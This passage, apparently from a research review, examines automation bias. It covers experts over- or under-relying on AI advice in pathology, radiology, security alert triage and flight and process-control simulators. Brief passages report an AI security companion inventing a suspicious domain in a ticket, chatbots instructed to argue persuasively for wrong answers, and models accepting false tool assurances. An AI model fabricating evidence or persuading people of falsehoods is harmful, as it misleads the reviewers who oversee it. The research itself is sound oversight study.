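In the coin-flip trial, the agent's influence did not reliably vary with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI, according to IT之家. The trial could have detected only a large difference, because it had 50 participants, most of whom were well qualified and most of whom followed the agent.

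Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. Accuracy improved overall with AI, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led experts to change a correct judgement. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

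The 7% and the analysts' 72 points measure different things. The pathology figure counts only harmful changes of mind, while the coin-flip figure counts every decision that the agent's side settled, and none of those was wrong. A closer comparison is how far the pathologists moved towards the AI whether or not it was right. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

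An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one, and for more under time pressure. Moving about halfway is sensible when the advice is sound and independent of one's own estimate, so this is not necessarily a fault. Time pressure did not make harmful changes of mind more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

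More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the AI. These are correlations among 28 people. Everyone worked alone first, so ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image may explain some of the 7%.

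The two results may be consistent because experience helps people recognise wrong answers, and the coin-flip trial didn't contain any. The mammogram experiment described earlier fits this, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, though still badly. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) fits it too. In this study of data-science work, 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a company's hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. They finished less as a result, so an employer who rewards speed would discourage the habits that protected them.

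Anthropic's usage data also seem to support the value of expertise. Sessions by users an AI model rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. But the model based its ratings partly on whether users corrected the agent and what they asked it to verify, so it would be circular to conclude from these data that experts check more.

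### Experts who trust the machine too little

Not all experts defer to AI. In an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, seeing an AI tool's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the tool, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than most of them. The paper says the tool beat two thirds of the radiologists, in a passage quoted in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, gives the share as about three quarters in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. By either figure, most of the radiologists would have done better by copying the tool.

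The average combines two opposite effects. Confident predictions from the tool, especially that a patient did not have a condition, made radiologists more accurate than they were without it, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate. Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the tool's evidence too little weight, which he calls AI neglect, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

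An analyst who counts the same evidence twice can overestimate a risk. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients who have it. The odds rise to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If the AI then reports the same shadow, its report adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow again multiplies the odds by six a second time and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. Even a radiologist who generally trusts the AI too little can be misled in this way.

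Moehring and colleagues also studied fact-checkers, who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overruled the AI even when its estimate was 95%, and when it was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. The main cause this time was the fact-checkers' overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information. In security work, the same habit would lead an analyst to dismiss a correct alarm.

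Experts can respond differently to the same advice depending on whether they think it came from an AI or a person. In *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos reported a preregistered experiment in which education experts reviewed the same student work with the same suggested grades. Some believed the grades came from an AI, and others believed they came from a person. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that when a suggested grade was harsher than the experts would have given, they raised it more if they thought it came from an AI. The gap in fairness was 22% larger under the AI label. This is a relative figure, so the difference in actual marks may be small.

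The stricter treatment of the AI was a mistake only if the harsh grades were undeserved. But the result counts against the idea that people defer to machines because they are machines, as did the earlier experiment in which civil servants followed an algorithm less than a human expert. This doesn't show that an AI label is a safeguard, because the analysts in the coin-flip trial knew they were working with an AI.

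The kind of help people received may explain these results better than the label does. The radiologists and fact-checkers received a probability on a type of question they were used to judging. The analysts received working code and a fluent argument, often about a choice they had not yet considered. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied such features while holding the rest constant. It does suggest that a general warning to distrust AI would be poor training. The radiologists needed to follow the tool more when its predictions were certain and less when they were uncertain. Moehring proposes teaching people to reason about such probabilities, and training AI tools to focus on information the human has missed so that their advice adds to the expert's own view.

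## AI assistants in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. Detection software raises an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern, and the team's analysts decide whether it is a real attack, which it rarely is. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them because they were overloaded. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a centre with 4,484 alerts a day would receive one alert linked to a real attack about every two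 days, among some 10,000 others.

### From alert to verdict

Junior analysts do the first sorting of alerts, called triage, and pass anything suspicious to more senior colleagues. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university. If an alert reports, for example, that a campus computer contacted a suspicious outside address, the analyst looks up the address in databases of known threats, searches the logs for the computer involved and finds out who owns it. The analyst then writes a report that closes or escalates the ticket. Analysts spend most of their time on this routine copying values between systems and only a small part of it making the judgement.

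AI now helps at every stage. Ndichu and colleagues sort the systems into those that filter out harmless alerts, rank the rest, group related alerts into incidents, and explain them to analysts. Some filters close alerts that no person has seen. The case for them is strong, because overloaded people miss attacks. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, gives the breach at the US retailer Target as an example of real warnings missed among too many alerts. But filters also miss real alerts, and Ndichu and colleagues give a miss rate below 2% as the usual limit for filters in live use. At the alert rates above, a 2% miss rate would mean closing about three real alerts a year.

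### Wrong "harmless" verdicts

Analysts investigate a "malicious" verdict, so they have a chance to discover if it is wrong. If they accept a wrong "harmless" verdict, they make an omission error by ending the investigation, and the intruder stays in the network until something else reveals them. That can take a long time. *CORTEX* cites an IBM report in which organisations took 241 days on average to identify and contain a breach.

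Few controlled experiments have given security analysts wrong AI verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-participant study but leaves it to future work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the main exception, a Microsoft trial in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group of 52 worked without them. The remaining analysts saw the emails in the order set by the agent but did not know about it.

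The agent had judged all these emails correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". The table shows how often analysts called each kind of email malicious.

| Email | The agent's verdict | Control group | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 83% | 54% |
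| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |

Of the analysts who saw the AI's wrong "not malicious" verdict on a malicious email, 46% missed the threat, compared with 17% of the control group. "Malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. Because each analyst saw only one such email, the 46% could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 59%, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

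On emails marked "not malicious", analysts also raised far fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.2, against 1.3 in the control group. They could still tell malicious emails from harmless ones almost as well as the control group, but they wanted stronger evidence before calling one malicious, so the misses do not mean that they had stopped thinking. Wanting stronger evidence was right to some extent, because Bono had told them that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and they earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. By the threshold formula given earlier, they should have called an email malicious only if the evidence was about five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one.

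The stakes differ in a real centre. If a missed intrusion does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.2, and analysts should overrule many "harmless" verdicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. This trial suggests that analysts need to know how harmful a miss would be as well as how accurate the system is.

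Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with such verdicts anyway. The trial's results support a more cautious conclusion. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts confirm 88% of those, so the centre catches 70%. If analysts also reviewed the remaining emails and caught 54% of the malicious ones, the total would rise to 81%, about the same as the control group's 79%. Automatic closing therefore misses about 11 of every 100 malicious emails that analysts would otherwise have caught, but it lets them find about three times as many per minute as they would without the agent. That trade-off may be acceptable for ordinary scams but not for an attack aimed at the finance director.

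### An AI companion in a working centre

Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university's centre. Two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts and built an AI companion that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts the report. It can read the centre's systems but not change them. For the last four months they offered it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced enough to notice its mistakes. Six analysts used it on the 108 tickets in the study, and three of them handled 100 of those. The analysts chose which alerts to give it. Many were ambiguous, such as signs of a tunnel that lets outsiders reach a computer inside the network, or incoming traffic that resembled malware but that the firewall had already blocked.

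The companion's text had a large influence on what analysts filed. They used its draft in 98 tickets, 35 of them word for word. They were more independent about its conclusions, keeping its verdict in 72 tickets and its recommended action in 74. The published counts give this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
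| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Banstola and colleagues regard the changes as a sign that analysts did not over-trust the companion. But whenever analysts departed from a definite verdict, they moved towards "harmless". They never overturned any of the 38 "benign" verdicts, the kind that let malicious emails through in Microsoft's trial. Real attacks are so rare, however, that all 38 may well have been correct.

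The study cannot settle this, because the analysts read the companion's reasoning before reaching their own conclusions and so were not independent judges of its accuracy. If the companion missed a log entry, an analyst working from its report would probably miss it too, and the two would agree. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

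The analysts distrusted the companion at first. In the first four weeks they used it on about 1% of the centre's tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where it had found its evidence. In the last four weeks, analysts used it on 48% of tickets. Other changes to the companion may have contributed, but the screenshots made checking much easier. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm that a search result is genuine, but not to find out whether the companion failed to make a search it should have made.

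In one ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as evidence of vigilance, but nobody knows how many similar errors analysts missed. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. In 26 tickets, they deleted its statement of uncertainty, so a colleague reading the closed ticket later would find a firmer conclusion than the companion had given.

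Analysts often had a good reason to be more certain. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign, 15 were the same tunnel warning, and they knew that students often set up tunnels for their own projects. That knowledge would also make them more likely to miss an intruder who used the same kind of tunnel.

The companion also saved time for its two heaviest users. One closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 by hand, and the other took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third frequent user took 20.6 minutes, no faster than their own estimate for complex tickets. Towards the end, one of the three said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

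### Calibrated trust or complacency

Mohsin and colleagues observed a similar growth in trust during war games at a simulated seaport. One team attacked the port's depth sensors, an iron-ore conveyor belt and a driverless train. The defenders had CyberAlly, an AI assistant based on an OpenAI model, which sorted alerts and proposed responses. At first, the defenders verified everything it suggested. As it proved accurate, they intervened only when necessary, and by the final scenario it handled most routine work alone. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, and investigation time fell from three hours to one.

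Mohsin and colleagues describe the decline in checking as trust that CyberAlly earned. That may be right, but complacency would also have reduced checking. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 50 about industrial machinery, where the assistant is often wrong, and 950 about phishing, where it rarely is. An analyst with calibrated trust might check only the 50 machinery alerts. A complacent analyst might check 50 alerts at random, of which only two or three are about machinery. Both check 5% of the alerts, so the total number of checks does little to distinguish them.

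To tell calibrated trust from over-trust, a centre would need to know how often the assistant errs on each kind of alert and whether analysts check the error-prone kinds more. It would also need to plant wrong verdicts, both early on and after months of good performance, and measure how often analysts catch them and how often they reject correct ones. If trust is calibrated, analysts should keep catching the errors that matter and check more after the assistant makes a mistake. War game organisers are well placed to collect this data because they know which attacks took place. Mohsin and colleagues call misclassifications rare but do not count the attacks that both CyberAlly and the defenders missed.

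Seeded tests are more practical than re-examining closed alerts at random, which would take far too long in live work. If one alert in 10,000 is real, analysts would have to redo about 10,000 investigations to find one real alert, even if the assistant had wrongly closed every real one.

### Asking for a judgement first

One remedy is to make analysts commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The idea comes largely from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people seldom think through each AI suggestion and instead form a general habit of following the AI or not. They tested three designs meant to interrupt this habit, which they called cognitive forcing functions. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, the 200 participants came from a crowdworking site, so they were not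 security analysts.

These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's suggestions did, but Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the designs may be least effective for the reviewers most prone to over-reliance.

Withholding the AI's answer altogether can lead to under-reliance. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested a system that withheld the AI's recommendation when the person seemed more likely to be right. This helped when the AI was wrong, but when the AI was right, people did worse than those who saw its advice. Showing the advice after people have stated their own view avoids this problem, but they again feel pressure to defer to the AI. Analysts in the coin-flip trial often gave up a view they had already stated.

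In a security operations centre, the main drawback of making analysts investigate an alert before seeing the companion's report is that the report would then save them almost no time. A reasonable compromise would be to require this for one in 20 tickets, chosen at random, and for every alert about the most important systems. The random tickets would also provide the independent judgements that the university study lacked.

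### Showing evidence without a recommendation

An assistant can also present the evidence and leave the decision to the analyst. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBuddy*, which selects the most relevant information about an alert and shows how it counts for or against each type of attack, but does not recommend one. Thirteen people tested it, and only one had used intrusion detection software before. Each classified four alerts with all the information on screen, four with ContextBuddy's selection, and four with the option to switch between the two.

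| Information shown | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All information | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| Free to switch between them | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

The selection made people faster and more accurate, but most of the gain came from harmless alerts that looked like attacks. Nobody classified these correctly with all the information, while seven of the 13 did with the selection. On real attacks that were hard to recognise, correct answers rose only from 11 to 12, and they fell to eight when people could switch between the two views. Fatigue may have contributed to this drop, because everyone did the switching condition last. Beginners may also have struggled when the two views seemed to conflict.

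None of the experiment's three conditions included a recommendation, so the results do not show that leaving one out helps. The difference between the conditions comes from the choice of information. That choice can also mislead, because a balanced display will still point to the wrong answer if the assistant leaves out the one log entry that matters. Experienced analysts might notice the omission, but Singh and colleagues have not yet tested the system with them.

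### AI as a second reviewer

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models, like people, can accept wrong verdicts from a tool. This matters because a centre might add a second AI to catch the wrong "harmless" verdicts that its staff accept. Liu and Gao asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code, accompanied by notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. A careful reader could have refuted either kind from the code.

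One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek identified 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check, which it then found. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The pattern held on average across seven other models, though the effect varied in size and was absent in one.

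When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Telling it within the main task to treat assurances as unverified seemed to work at first, but the improvement was not repeated on new code. Having it judge the code before seeing the notes also did little against false assurances. A separate verification step worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on code reserved for the final test. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been due to chance.

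The study covered isolated pieces of code and invented notes, and none of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the size of the effect may not carry over to alert triage in general. The finding is still a good reason not to show a second AI reviewer the first one's verdict. The second reviewer should get the original logs, or check each reassuring claim against them before judging the alert.

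## Training and teamwork in flight and process-control simulators

Researchers planted wrong machine advice in experiments long before AI assistants existed. In the 1990s, psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, ran simulated flights in which an automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one that wasn't there. They first measured how often people missed the unreported problems and acted on the false reports, then tested whether a second crew member or better training would help. Much of the early evidence on training comes from this work and a later series of experiments in Berlin.

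### Missing and false alerts

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of professional pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, even though researchers had reminded them of five other signs that a real fire would produce. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. An incident report based on a reviewer's honest memory may therefore cite evidence that was not there.

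Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. If so, an employer would gain little by telling staff that they must answer for their decisions.

In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid to find out whether the automation itself caused the errors. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events,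 the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. The last figure for unaided students on the "wrong instruction" events was calculated by subtraction from their total.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
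| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still helped overall, with about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it failed. At those rates, it would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about one event in five. But that calculation treats all events as equally important, which they would not be if an attacker chose when the aid failed.

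The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. On average they believed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Telling them that it was less reliable than they thought would have been false, and it would not have addressed the cause of their over-reliance. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but they may have given higher estimates because they had caught more of its failures.

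### Crews and individuals

Skitka's report also describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in a journal in 2000. It used the same task with 144 students; 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

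Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, though not necessarily one smaller than about one event in six. The members of a pair evidently often missed the same events. Both had the same aid to tell them when to look, so both may have been less watchful when it gave no alert. Skitka also mentions social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the work. In an earlier study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

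The students had no experience of working as a crew, and only the pilot could act on what either of them saw. Members of professional crews learn to question each other. Mosier and Skitka, with Dunbar and McDonnell, published a companion study of professional aircrews in 2001. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews, which is good reason not to assume that a professional crew will catch the automation's errors. But the simulation had no matching group of pilots flying alone, so it shows little about how much the second pilot contributes.

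### Warnings and instructions to verify

The experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they must. The third group received the same order to check, and also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

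| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must verify", with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others. For half the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared next to every instruction from the aid, which made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors.

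These results are compatible with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias, since even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. A one-third reduction in commission errors is still useful, given that the explanation was short and cost almost nothing. The students took the test immediately after training, so these results don't show whether the reduction lasts.

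### Meeting failures during training

Psychologists in Berlin instead let trainees experience the automation's failures. The trainees supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Trainees could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, which stayed on screen for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to keep them busy.

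Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first full test in 2008, with 24 participants. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. Whether they were also less likely to follow wrong advice is much less certain, because only 21% of participants, or about five people, accepted the wrong diagnosis in the test, too few for a useful comparison between the groups.

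*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a companion experiment on alarm failures, in which 23 engineering students trained on ten faults. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the faults. The others had an aid that worked perfectly, but were warned that it might fail. Both groups recorded the faults they noticed and received feedback after each round, so students whose aid had failed also learned of any failures they had overlooked.

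In the test, the aid correctly reported nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned about such failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The students with that experience had checked the readings about a third more often when no alarm was showing. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, however, both groups did equally badly, and 74% of all participants followed it.

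The difference in omission errors also disappeared once the warned group had met one failure. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of them overlooked it, against 18% of the experienced group. They had learned about as much from one failure in live work as the others had from training. Learning this way may be acceptable where the first failure is obvious and does little harm, but a missed intrusion often leaves nothing on screen for the reviewer to learn from.

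The clearest evidence that experience can reduce commission errors comes from a larger follow-up, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Half of its 88 engineering students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. Each student then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

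| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant but imprecise, plausibly anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the count was three errors against two, so there is no evidence of lasting protection.

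Students who met the early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% for the others, and the gap persisted throughout the session. They did not spend significantly longer checking. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as it recovered. The experiment counted wrong diagnoses that students accepted but not correct ones that they rejected, so it can't rule out that some had become too suspicious.

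### Why the benefits are narrow

The explanation of automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a warning works only if people remember it at the right moment. A wrong instruction gives them something on screen to doubt, but nothing prompts them when an alert is missing. To catch the omission, they must keep looking at the gauges while nothing seems to be happening and other work competes for their attention. Skitka and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason.

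Experience of failure can change behaviour during those quiet periods, because people who have experienced a missed alarm stop assuming that silence means all is well. But the lesson applies only to the function that failed. Students who had experienced missed alarms did not become more suspicious of diagnoses. In the earlier experiment with wrong diagnoses, according to Bahner and colleagues, participants did not check the readings more often when there was no alarm. Participants seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis almost independently.

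One automated function can be reliable when another isn't, so training must include a failure of every function that matters. Security analysts who have practised only on false alarms, for example, have had no practice with an attack that the software marks as harmless. Bahner and colleagues recommend covering each automated function and the ways it can fail.

Training people to verify relies on habit, and the Berlin experiments found a weakness in this approach. All the participants learned to diagnose faults by hand and to check the aid. Of the 11 who followed the last wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, six had skipped a necessary reading, while five had looked at all the readings they needed. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five could not report them correctly. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have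 fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They had seen signs of it in an earlier experiment, where 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the figures contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. The numbers are small, but the problem is serious for any organisation that relies on activity logs to prove human oversight, because a log can show that a reviewer opened the evidence but not that they took it in. Occasionally asking reviewers what the evidence showed, as the Berlin researchers did, would be a better test.

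The design of the aid may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Wrong information from an aid led to worse decisions than having no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. This supports showing evidence without a recommendation. In the Berlin simulator, however, people followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair.

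### Exposure to the errors of current AI systems

Participants in the simulators could tell when a diagnosis had been wrong, because the warning light stayed red after the repair. Chatbot users often have no such signal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Most of the advisers were chatbots instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some chatbots had been right in every earlier conversation, and others had always been wrong.

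When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so constant errors did not make a chatbot less persuasive. The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about what they would get by guessing, and people who don't know the answer can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. Staff are therefore unlikely to learn much from seeing an AI's errors unless someone points them out.

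Feedback did not make people good at telling right advice from wrong. Jones and colleagues found that participants were more easily persuaded of the truth than of a falsehood only when they had been very confident in their original answer. A bad record probably made people reject correct advice about as readily as wrong advice. That is reasonable with a chatbot that is always wrong, but would be under-reliance with one that is usually right.

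The closest recent equivalent to showing people failures before they start work is an experiment with 577 US adults, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). Each participant saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly.

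A person who cares only about average winnings should bid the reward multiplied by the chance of success. The second column shows that bid for the success rate participants had just seen.

| Failures in ten attempts | Bid implied by that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More failures lowered bids by only $0.06, where the success rate would have justified a drop of $0.20. The group that saw a single failure bid far below what the tool's record seemed to warrant. This could be under-reliance, but participants had to write their own descriptions for the tool and may have doubted their ability or disliked the risk of losing money. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, although an error on a simple task might seem more alarming. The experiment measured willingness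 to use the tool. Participants were not asked to check its output, so the results don't show whether seeing failures makes people better reviewers.

Other recent evidence on under-reliance is mixed. Users interviewed or surveyed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said that encountering invented facts had not destroyed their trust in chatbots. They said they checked more when the stakes were high, though people tend to overstate how careful they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of cases where it could have helped, and abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice in 1.7%.

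Several experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested other remedies, such as disclaimers, highlighting or descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. People see these while they work, so they do not have to remember what they learned in a training session. But participants in Skitka's experiment also saw the word "Verify" as they worked, and it had no effect, perhaps because it appeared next to both right and wrong instructions. With a description of where the AI tends to fail, people at least know which outputs to check more closely.

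There is very little evidence on how long the effects of encountering failures last. In the small study *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned to predict a robot's choices and were tested immediately and again after a delay. Those who had studied deliberately wrong examples improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got worse, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The study measured how well people understood the robot, not how carefully they would check it after months of correct decisions.

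## Doctors and officer cadets taught about AI

The trainees in the flight and spacecraft simulators practised on the same automation they would later supervise. AI literacy courses are more general and teach what AI systems can do, how they go wrong and how to check their answers. They cost little and stay useful when the software changes, and the European Union's AI law includes provisions on staff training. The evidence that they protect people from wrong AI advice is limited. The most relevant studies tested doctors who had taken a course and cadets at the US Military Academy, but neither study assigned the training at random.

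### Doctors after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the others saw unaltered suggestions. Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

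| Score | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm of a wrong suggestion, because they include the three cases with good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the unadjusted loss on those cases was twice as large, about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by it, so the average loss among those who did consult it must have been larger still.

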